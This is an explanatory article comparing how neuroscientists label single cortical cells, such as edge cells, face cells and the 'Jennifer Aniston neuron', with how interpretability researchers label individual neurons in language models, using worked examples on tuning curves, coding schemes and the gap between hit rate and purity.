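# Single-neuron tuning in the cortex and the reading of individual units in neural networks

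## What it means to say that one unit stands for one feature

Single-neuron tuning is the way one nerve cell's activity depends on some property of what an animal sees, hears, remembers or does. A cell in the visual part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, may fire fast when an upright edge crosses one spot in the field of view and hardly at all when the edge lies flat. Since the 1950s neuroscientists have argued over whether a cell like this can stand for one thing. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, now have the same argument about the numbers inside those networks. Many had given up on reading neurons one at a time, but the argument reopened in October 2026, when Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that people can understand most neurons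 in current language models.

Here, a *unit* is one nerve cell in a brain or one number that an artificial network computes. A *feature* is a property of the input or upcoming output that the system represents, such as an edge at 45 degrees or a reference to Colorado.

### Recording a cell and drawing its tuning curve

Nerve cells communicate mainly through brief electrical impulses, called spikes. To record one cell, an experimenter lowers a very thin electrode into the brain until its tip is close enough to the cell that its spikes can be told apart from its neighbours'. The experimenter then presents each of a set of stimuli several times, because the response varies from trial to trial, and counts the spikes. A plot of the average firing rate against one property of the stimulus is the cell's tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory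 Coding*, call the tuning curve the standard tool for describing sensory neurons.

A hypothetical cell fires 40 spikes a second to an upright bar, 25 to a bar leaning 20 degrees to either side, and 5 to any bar leaning more than 60. The obvious label, "upright-bar cell", describes only the peak of this tuning curve. Someone who sees only the firing rate often cannot work out which bar was shown. A rate of 25 fits a left lean and a right lean equally well, and perhaps a faint upright bar, while a rate of 5 fits a third of all possible angles.

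A cell is not always most informative about the stimulus that drives it hardest. Butts and Goldman calculated how much the responses of a model cell with a bell-shaped tuning curve reduce uncertainty about each stimulus. When firing varied little between trials, the cell was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest and a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in firing rate. With four times the variability, it was most informative at the peak, because only very high rates still stood out from the noise. Researchers nonetheless tend to name a cell after whatever drives it hardest, and *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* treats this habit as a persistent source of misreading.

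A unit must be both selective and invariant to stand for one feature. *Selectivity* means responding to few things, and *invariance* means responding to the same thing however it appears. A cell that fires to one photograph of a woman, but to no other picture of her, is selective but not invariant, so it does not stand for her.

### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron borrows the name and little of the biology. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line:

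$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

One common choice of $\sigma$ replaces every negative sum with zero, so the neuron stays inactive until its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold set by the constant $b$. The result $a$, called the activation, corresponds to the firing rate. Training sets the weights, and no engineer decides what the neuron responds to.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that carry a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word (a token). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately by multiplying its numbers by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying by another matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines a neuron as one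 of the numbers between the two matrices. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's effect on the rest of the model as its activation times one fixed vector, added to the residual stream. A label can therefore be right about what activates a neuron but wrong about what the neuron adds, or the reverse.

### Eight objects in three codes

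Whether a reader can interpret one unit depends on the code it belongs to. Suppose a system must represent eight objects, one at a time, with units that are either active (1) or silent (0). It could give each object its own unit, or number the objects in binary and use only three units.

| Object | Eight units, one each | Three units, binary |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 10000000 | 000 |
| key | 01000000 | 001 |
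| shoe | 00100000 | 010 |
| bell | 00010000 | 011 |
| drum | 00001000 | 100 |
| lamp | 00000100 | 101 |
| coin | 00000010 | 110 |
| book | 00000001 | 111 |

The middle column is a *local* code. If its fifth unit is active, the object is the drum, and there is no need to check the other seven units. The right-hand column is a dense *distributed* code, in which many units together represent each object. If its leftmost unit is active, four of the eight objects remain possible (the drum, lamp, coin and book), and the other two units are needed to identify the right one.

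A silent unit in the local code rules out only one of the eight objects, while a silent unit in the binary code still rules out four. Averaged over all eight objects, one local unit supplies about 0.54 bits of information and one binary unit supplies a full bit. The easiest unit to name is therefore not always the most informative one to record. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* makes the same point about real cells and eight directions of movement. A decoder that reads one cell responding to a single direction can only guess among the other seven, while a decoder that reads one broadly tuned cell can make an educated guess about all eight.

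*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) gives the general rule that, with $N$ on-off units, a local code can represent at most $N$ items and a dense code up to $2^N$. But the dense code can become ambiguous when two items occur together. If key is 001 and shoe is 010, activating both patterns at once produces 011, which is the pattern for bell, even though no bell is present.

A *sparse* code lies in between: a small share of the units is active for each item. If each object activates two of the eight units, the code can represent 28 objects, and knowing that a particular unit is active narrows the possibilities from 28 to 7. Földiák (2002) argues in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that the brain uses some such compromise. The grandmother cell, a hypothetical cell that responds to one familiar person and nothing else, is an example of the local extreme.

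In the binary example, the leftmost unit seems impossible to label because drum, lamp, coin and book have nothing obvious in common. If the eight objects are instead toy blocks that are large or small, red or blue, and round or square, each unit can carry one of those properties. The patterns of ones and zeros stay the same, but the leftmost unit now means "large". A code can therefore be both distributed over objects and local over features. The disputed claim is about features, so it depends on what a reader is willing to count as a single feature.

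Neuroscience and machine learning use different terms for units that don't fit a single label. A brain cell has *mixed selectivity* when its response depends on two or more variables of a task, and the mixing is nonlinear when their effects do not simply add. An artificial neuron is *polysemantic* when it responds to several things that look unrelated. The terms are not equivalent, because experimenters establish mixed selectivity by varying the task, while polysemanticity depends partly on how someone judges a list of examples. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that this judgment can change with what counts as one concept.

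### Two claims that sound alike

"The unit fires when the feature is present" and "the feature is present when the unit fires" are different claims, and much of the trouble with labels comes from evidence for one passing as evidence for the other. Invented counts show the gap. Someone shows a network 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of dogs, and records one unit:

| | Unit fires | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
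| Dog | 95 | 5 |
| No dog | 495 | 9,405 |

The unit fires on 95% of the dogs and on only 5% of everything else, which sounds like a dog detector. But it fires 590 times in all, and 495 of those photographs contain no dog. A person who saw the unit fire and announced a dog would be right 16% of the time. The reason is that dogs are rare:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{dog}) \, P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{fires})} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.059} \approx 0.16$$

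The 95% is the unit's *hit rate*, and we can call the 16% its *purity*. The usual term for purity is "precision", but the literature uses that word for both quantities. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses it for purity, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the hit rate.

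Gale and colleagues found a real unit that is a poor butterfly detector at any activation threshold. It is in AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, a purity of 98%, which would have made it a butterfly detector by an earlier study's criterion. But the test set held 1,241 Monarchs, so that strict threshold caught only about 5% of them, and 72 butterfly images did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, the unit catches at least 82% of the Monarchs, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. The unit probably responds to some visual property that Monarchs have more often than other things do.

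### Five tests for a label

A label can fail in more ways than these counts show. Five tests cover the main ones, and all apply, at least in principle, to both a cell in a monkey and a neuron in a chatbot.

*Breadth* is whether the label holds on a wide sample of inputs. Földiák explains that this is hard to establish in cortical recordings because an experimenter has limited time with each cell. A cell that responds to one picture in a hundred may respond to many others that nobody showed it. Experimenters also move on from cells whose preferences they cannot find, which skews the sample they report. A researcher can run millions of inputs through a network but still look at too few of them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". A check on ten passages, half of them the ones that activate the neuron most strongly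 and half random, will almost never include "2001", so the wrong label can get a perfect score.

The test of *range* is whether a label that fits a unit's strongest responses also fits its weak ones. Butts and Goldman note that in cortex, a low firing rate could come from almost any stimulus in the flat part of the tuning curve. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether this undermines the label depends on how much the weak activations contribute to the model's predictions. Researchers can test this by keeping only the strongest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Tigges and colleagues did this in one model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports it for 23 models.

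Tuning curves and lists of examples show only correlations. To test for *use*, an experimenter silences or drives the unit and checks whether behavior changes as the label implies. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network merely encodes from information that it uses, and they test for use by swapping values. For example, a model completes "The year after 1998 is" with 1999. The experimenter runs the same prompt again, but gives one neuron the value it had when the prompt contained 2005. If that neuron carries the year, the answer should become 2006.

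*Basis* is the least intuitive of the five. The activations of a thousand units define a point in a space with a thousand axes, and any slanted direction through that space, such as 0.6 of one unit plus 0.8 of another, also yields a number for every input that someone could label. The reason to prefer the axes is that the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so the architecture singles them out as what researchers call a *privileged basis*. This does not guarantee that training puts features there. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A fair test compares single units with random directions and with learned ones, usually those of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few entries from a long list of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with sparse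 autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found the neurons just as sparse a basis.

The last test, *completeness*, is whether other units also carry the feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a feature from only $k$ neurons, and varied $k$ to see how many were needed. There is good reason to expect duplicates, since they improve reliability. Földiák calculates that duplicating a unit that works 99% of the time raises reliability to 99.99% if the two fail independently. Duplicates also complicate the test of use, because other pathways can compensate for a silenced unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. Removing a unit may therefore have no effect even if the unit carries exactly the feature it is labelled with.

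### What "predict" could mean

With these tests, we can ask more exactly for which inputs, response strengths and uses a label holds for a given unit. We can also ask whether someone who knew only the results from cortex would have predicted the answer for a network. "Predicted" could mean three things here.

Some facts about brains might also hold for networks. For example, if a certain share of cortical cells passes the test of breadth, a similar share of artificial neurons might too. The evidence for this has to come from single units. Researchers have reported that image networks and the visual cortex treat the same pictures as similar, but they compared distances between whole patterns of activity. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) reviews how the tuning of the cells determines those distances. The distances do not determine the tuning, because rotating all the axes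 changes every unit's tuning without changing any distance, so two systems could have identical distances and no similar units.

Brains and artificial networks might both develop units that stand for one feature because they face similar pressures. Foldiak and Endres list several pressures toward sparse codes in the brain: spikes use energy, simple learning rules work better on sparse patterns, and a natural scene has few causes compared with its millions of pixels. The last applies to any system that learns from the world. Saving energy does not apply to artificial networks in the same way, because an ordinary network computes every neuron's output even when it is zero. Predictions from one system to the other based on shared causes are therefore reliable only to the extent that the pressures on the two match.

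People who study brains and people who study networks might also make the same errors of method. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for networks, including sparse autoencoders that find seemingly meaningful features in a network with random weights. It also discusses reverse inference, a problem in brain imaging where researchers infer one mental function from activity in a region. This confuses hit rate with purity for a whole region rather than a single unit. If the two fields share such errors, interpretability researchers could use the history of cortical recording to predict which mistakes they will make,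 even if brains and networks work in entirely different ways.

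## Edge cells and face cells in the visual cortex

The practice of naming single cortical cells after what drives them owes most to the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In the late 1950s they began recording from the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They started with small round spots, which drive cells in the eye well, but the cortical cells did not respond. One day in 1958, after hours on a single cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and "the cell went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the edge of the glass, not the dot. The edge cast a thin straight shadow on the retina, and the cell fired when that shadow lay at a particular angle.

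### Simple cells, complex cells and their wiring

Hubel and Wiesel described their first edge cells in 1959. Their larger study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), covered 303 cells from 40 cats. Each cat was anaesthetised, given a muscle relaxant to keep its eyes still, and placed facing a screen 1.5 metres away. Hubel and Wiesel projected spots, slits, edges and dark bars onto the screen and drew each cell's receptive field, the region where light changes the cell's firing, on a sheet of paper. They kept patterns of light in view while they lowered the electrode so that they could find cells that fire only in response to a stimulus.

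They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field consists of parallel strips. Light on one strip raises the firing rate and light on its neighbour lowers it, so a light that covers the whole field has almost no effect. For a cell with a narrow excitatory strip down the middle, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just filled the strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response.

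The other 70 cells were complex. They also needed a stimulus at a particular orientation, but they tolerated changes in its position. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across, but not to round spots of any size. The counts of simple and complex cells are uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have proved complex on closer study.

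Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme that starts with the relay cells between eye and cortex, which all have round receptive fields. If several relay cells with fields in a row all excite one cortical cell, that cell gets its strongest input when a slit of light lies along the row. This cortical cell is a simple cell, and it works roughly like an artificial neuron, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. If several simple cells prefer the same angle but have staggered positions, and all excite one further cell, that cell responds to an edge at that angle at any of those positions and is called a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel had not traced the connections, and they called the scheme tentative.

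They pointed out that a complex cell is in one sense less selective than the cells that feed it, because it is still selective for angle but no longer for position. They also imagined repeating the step, so that complex cells would feed a cell that responds to a whole shape wherever it appears. But they saw that complex cells are difficult to label. A map made with small spots predicts how a simple cell will respond, but for a complex cell the experimenter has to find a good stimulus by trial and error, and can easily over- or underestimate how complicated the best one is.

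### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow (1972) turned findings like these into a general theory of perception, stated as five "dogmas". First, to understand the brain, we should look at how individual cells interact, rather than at anything larger or smaller. Second, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible. Third, experience and development fit cells to patterns that recur in the world. Fourth, a high-level cell stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word names. Fifth, faster firing in such a cell means greater certainty that the pattern is present.

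This is a strong claim for single cells, but Barlow did not think one cell was enough. The neuroscientist Charles Gross explains in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002) that Barlow rejected the grandmother cell because what we see varies in too many ways at once for a single cell to represent it. Barlow expected a small number of active cells for each percept and named them "cardinal" cells. Because there are more cardinals than popes, the name contrasts them with William James's "pontifical" cell, a single cell to which all consciousness attaches.

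Barlow meant the dogma about firing rate for high-level cells, but V1 already shows what is difficult about it. Suppose a cell's rate is the contrast of an edge, $c$, times a factor $g$ that depends on how far the edge's angle $\theta$ is from the cell's preferred angle $\theta_0$:

$$r = c \, g(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Take the hypothetical upright-bar cell again, with $g$ equal to 40 at the preferred angle, 25 at 20 degrees away, 12 at 40 degrees and 5 at 60 degrees. Its 25 spikes a second for a full-contrast edge that leans 20 degrees is also its rate for an upright edge with a contrast of 0.625, because 0.625 × 40 = 25. Two more cells with the same tuning, one for edges that lean 40 degrees left and one for edges that lean 40 degrees right, remove the ambiguity:

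| Edge | Left-leaning cell | Upright cell | Right-leaning cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, upright | 7.5 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Strong, 20° left | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Strong, 20° right | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Halving the contrast halves all three rates but doesn't change their ratios, so the ratios give the angle and the overall level gives the contrast. Nobody can read the angle from the upright cell alone, because its rate falls both when the edge is fainter and when it leans. A defender of Barlow can still fairly say that the rate measures the evidence for an upright edge, which is weaker in both cases.

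### Why edges?

Hubel and Wiesel found edge cells without explaining why a visual system should have them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation in 1996 that made Barlow's preference for few active cells into something a computer could optimise. They cut small patches from photographs of natural scenes and looked for a set of templates $\phi_i$ that could rebuild any patch $I$ as a weighted sum, with as few large weights $a_i$ as possible. For each patch the computer minimises

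$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $S$ can be the absolute value of $a_i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. With the templates fixed, the computer finds the weights that minimize $E$ for each patch. It then adjusts the templates slightly to lower $E$ across many patches, and repeats both steps.

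Besides reducing activity, the sparsity penalty acts on each weight separately, so it picks out particular axes where many would allow equally good reconstruction. Suppose one set of templates rebuilds an edge with a single weight of 1, and another rebuilds it just as well with four weights of 0.5. The squared weights sum to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not favour either set. The absolute values sum to 1 for the single weight and 2 for the four, so the sparsity penalty favours the set with a template for that edge.

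After training on natural scenes, most of the templates were small patches of parallel light and dark strips, each at one place, one angle and one scale. They look like the receptive fields of simple cells. The program had no built-in information about edges, so the result suggests that V1 has edge cells because a few edges can describe much of a natural scene. It does not show that the cat's brain minimises $E$, and methods for finding statistically independent components produce similar templates. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers now use on language models, descend from this work.

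Olshausen and Field themselves thought that such models explained little of V1. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), they estimated that experimenters had sampled about 40% of the kinds of cell in V1, since electrodes and search methods favour large, active cells that respond to simple stimuli. For those cells, the standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in response to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% of V1 unexplained. The multiplication is rough, but the biased sampling weakens the claim that most V1 cells are edge detectors. Cadena and colleagues (2019) later used deep networks to predict the responses of monkey V1 cells to natural images, and explained about half of the variation that repeats from trial to trial. These networks improve on the older models, but the features they use are harder to name than edges.

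### From edges to faces

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy and predicted that single cells would respond to faces, hands and other familiar objects. Gross and his colleagues soon reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, that fired selectively to hands and to faces. But Gross concedes that even the most selective face cells usually fire to a range of faces, though more weakly to some than to others. A face cell's firing can therefore distinguish faces from objects such as fruit, but it was still unclear what the differences in its firing rate between faces meant.

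In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) described faces with a coordinate system. They marked 58 landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth, on each of 200 photographs, and used the landmark positions to define each face's shape. They then warped every photograph to the average shape and called the remaining differences, such as skin tone and the brightness of the eyes, appearance. Using a statistical method that finds the directions of greatest variation, they reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Each face became a point $\mathbf{f}$ in a 50-dimensional space, and nearly any point in the region they used gave a realistic face.

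They generated 2,000 faces this way and showed them to two monkeys while recording 205 cells in the face patches, small regions that respond much more to faces than to other objects. The rate of a typical cell was close to

$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f} + c_0$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed direction in face space, the cell's preferred axis. The rate rises steadily along this axis and is flat in every direction at right angles to it. Take a face space with two dimensions and a cell whose axis is (0.6, 0.8). The face (2, −1) gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the face (−2, 2) gives −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4. The two faces lie on opposite sides of the average and look nothing alike, but the cell cannot tell them apart.

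Chang and Tsao tested this by measuring a cell's axis during the recording and then building faces for that cell. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5% as much along the main direction at right angles to the axis as along the axis itself. They also compared the axis model with an exemplar model, in which a cell fires most to one face and less to faces further from it. The axis model explained 57% of the variance and the exemplar model 42%, out of a maximum of about 71% set by noise in the recordings.

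Some cells had looked like detectors for individuals because they fired to only a few faces. The axis code explains why those faces often looked nothing alike. They all lie far out along the cell's axis but differ in directions that do not affect its response. Such a cell follows a simple rule, but the rule is visible only with the right coordinates and the weaker responses included. Someone who saw only the top few images would probably call the cell polysemantic.

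Because the code is linear, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from the cells' responses with a linear decoder. They fitted it to the responses to 1,999 faces and used it to estimate the 50 numbers describing the remaining one. The reconstructed faces strongly resemble the originals, and the decoder picked the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. In a commentary on their paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) deny that this reveals the code for recognising individuals. They have a point, since a decoder shows what information the cells carry but not whether the monkey uses it.

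It is also unclear whether "eye shape" or "position along a mixed axis" is the better label for a cell. Most of the 50 dimensions change several parts of the face at once; the leading shape dimension changes the hairline, face width and eye height together. But *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, from another group, reports that when the eyes, mouth, head and body were swapped between pictures of monkeys, cells in the anterior patches responded mostly to single parts and hardly at all to particular combinations. This weak response to combinations is compatible with an additive code like Chang and Tsao's.

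### Familiar faces and changing axes

Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for individuals. The psychologist Jeff Bowers, one of the few open defenders of grandmother cells, replies in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that they did not test the theory. He argues that the theory predicts such cells only for familiar things, and the monkeys were looking at human strangers. In the version Bowers defends, a cell responds most to one familiar person and more weakly to similar people, and recognition happens when the cell's firing rate passes a threshold.

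He is right about the experiment. Even a later study of the same face patches, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, notes that researchers had examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces. That study also tested familiar faces and found that many cells' preferred axes rotate for them late in the response. The cells still use an axis code after the rotation, which counts against Bowers in these patches, though not in brain areas further along the visual pathway. The rotation also means that a cell's label can depend on whether the monkey knows the face.

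The label that fits a cell can also change while a monkey looks at a single unfamiliar face. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 other objects and computed each cell's axis in windows of 20 milliseconds. At first a cell had the same axis for faces and objects, which separated faces from everything else. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axis changed. In one patch, 62% of the cells reversed direction along the main dimensions of the object space, and cells became tuned to finer differences between faces. Objects caused no such switch. Their decoder, trained on the early responses, failed completely on the later ones. Chang and Tsao had counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their axes average over both codes.

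### Do single cells line up with nameable factors?

An axis code can use any axes. If every cell's axis were an arbitrary mixture of age, sex and face width, a linear decoder could work just as well, but no single cell would represent a feature we could name. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for more natural axes with a β-VAE, a network that encodes each picture in a few units and rebuilds the picture from them. As in Olshausen and Field's method, training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty. Here the penalty, weighted by the number β, pushes the units towards independence. One such network, trained on 2,100 unlabelled faces, ended up with 11 informative units. Adjusting one unit changes, for example, the face's age or whether it smiles.

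Higgins and colleagues compared these units with 159 face cells that Chang and Tsao's group had recorded, and scored how well a single unit could account for each cell. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model tested, including the hand-built face space. When they replaced the cells with random mixtures, each a weighted average of all 159 cells with only positive weights, the score fell almost to that of a random baseline. This is direct evidence that the individual cells matter, since mixing cells can preserve their information while destroying their match to single units. However, the test was lenient, because a small rotation of the axes would have been harder to tell from the real cells than these averages were.

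The network could also reconstruct faces it had never seen from the responses of only 12 cells, one for each unit. Each cell supplied a single number and the rest came from what the network had learned about faces, but rival networks needed more than twice as many cells to produce similar or worse pictures.

The unit names are the weakest part of the study. Three hundred people chose a label for each unit from 17 options, and on average 32% chose the most popular one, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so only some units have a meaning that is obvious to most people. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single unit that explained more than half of what all 50 dimensions of the hand-built space explained together. The spike counts also covered 50 to 350 milliseconds, a window that includes the switch Shi and colleagues later found.

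### The two kinds of cell on the five tests

| Test | Edge cells in V1 | Face cells in temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good for slits and edges, much weaker for natural scenes | Good for unfamiliar faces; different axes for objects and for familiar faces |
| Range | Poor: a middling rate fits a faint edge or a tilted one | Good for position along an axis, within one time window |
| Use | No evidence from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings | Evidence for whole patches, not for single cells |
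| Basis | Good: edge templates are what a sparsity penalty selects | Fair: single cells match learned factors better than broad averages do |
| Completeness | Poor | Poor |

Hubel and Wiesel could not test whether the brain used a cell's response, because their cats were anesthetized and performed no task. For faces, Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating a face patch distorted how faces looked but did not affect other objects. These experiments link the patch to seeing faces, but the current reaches many cells with different axes, so the results are weak evidence for the label on any one cell.

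Both kinds of cell also have many near-duplicates. Hubel and Wiesel found that cells with the same preferred angle lie together in columns of thousands of cells that run through the depth of the cortex. Higgins and colleagues found similar redundancy when they matched small groups of face cells against the whole set of 159. The scores fell short of a perfect match, in which each cell matches only itself, because other cells in the set responded in similar ways.

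## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and the grandmother-cell debate

Chang and Tsao's monkeys looked at strangers, but the grandmother-cell theory is about familiar people. The best evidence on familiar people comes from human patients and a part of the brain further along the visual pathway than the face patches. The theory is older than this evidence, and Gross tells its history in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*.

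Konorski called the cells he predicted in 1967 "gnostic units". He drew on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy and on the effects of brain damage. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some patients lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces. Konorski proposed that gnostic units for the same kind of thing lie together in one area, so that a single injury can destroy them all.

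The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he can't remember his own. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house but has no idea who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. In the story, thousands of cells rather than one respond to the same person, and the surgeon shows what they do by removing them. Much of the later debate is about these two points.

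### The recordings of 2005

When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of these electrodes can pick up the spikes of nearby neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming lasting memories.

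In the morning, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's life. The researchers quickly identified which pictures had set off a response. Later they showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient only had to indicate whether it showed a human face.

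They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells. The other 650 were "multi-units", mixtures of spikes from several cells that the software could not separate. To count as a response, a unit's firing had to exceed its average baseline by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

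The most famous unit was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired about five spikes in response to each of seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and almost none to most of the other 80 pictures, including photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. A photograph and a written name have no shape in common, so the response must depend on what they mean to the patient. A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which this patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

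To test for invariance, the researchers calculated how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of one person from all the others. The score is the chance that a random picture of that person draws more spikes than a random picture of something else. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and the Aniston unit scored 1.00. They called a unit invariant if its score was higher than those for 99 random sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this criterion, about 5% of all those recorded, with a median score of 0.94. Only eight units responded to both a person and that person's name, so the Halle Berry cell is rare even among these. Researchers now call cells of this kind concept cells.

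A cell with a high score can still have low purity, because the score doesn't depend on how rare the preferred thing is. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, describes a very selective cell that responded to a picture of Stonehenge. The cell fired 45% of its spikes in response to that picture and the rest during 11 other pictures or between trials. Treating any single spike as a sign of Stonehenge would be wrong more than half the time, even in a session where one picture in twelve showed it.

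Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells. One of their reasons was that eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. But six of those eight were multi-units, which weakens the evidence because each may have combined the signals of two neighbouring cells. Their better reason was that if each cell represented only one of all the things a person knows, showing about 90 pictures in half an hour would hardly ever be enough to find the one a cell responded to.

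### How many things does one cell respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this point about luck into a calculation. Let $a$ be the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given cell respond. Suppose the cell responds to one of 100 pictures of different things. If every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, then afterwards

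$$p(a \mid 1 \text{ of } 100) \propto a(1-a)^{99}$$

This is highest at $a = 1/100$, so for someone who knows 10,000 things, the best guess is that the cell responds to about 100 of them. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from one cell, and 95% of the probability lies between roughly 24 and 540 things.

This calculation can mislead because we noticed the cell only when it responded. If there were 1,000 true grandmother cells, each for one of the 10,000 things, about ten of them would respond to one picture each in a set of 100, and each would look exactly like the cell in the example. To tell the two possibilities apart, we also need to count the cells that did not respond.

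Waydo and colleagues analysed whole sessions, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit were a grandmother cell for one of 10,000 things, we would expect about 0.37 units (42 × 88 / 10,000) to respond per session. The actual average was 7.9. A defender of grandmother cells could answer that the brain may keep more cells for the celebrities and relatives in the pictures than for other things, but these people would need about twenty times their share of cells to explain the result.

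The estimate of $a$ depends on the threshold for counting a response. With the threshold of five standard deviations, the mean estimate was 0.54% and the most likely value 0.23%. With a threshold of three, these rose to 1.2% and 0.70%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, then at 0.54% a cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells, so each object would activate about five million, which means a single concept cell falls far short on the test of completeness.

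These averages may not describe a typical cell. The model assumes that all cells have the same $a$. With $a$ at 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responsive units per session, each responding to 1.3 pictures on average. The recordings contained half as many responsive units, which responded to at least two pictures each on average. Some cells must therefore respond to many more pictures than others.

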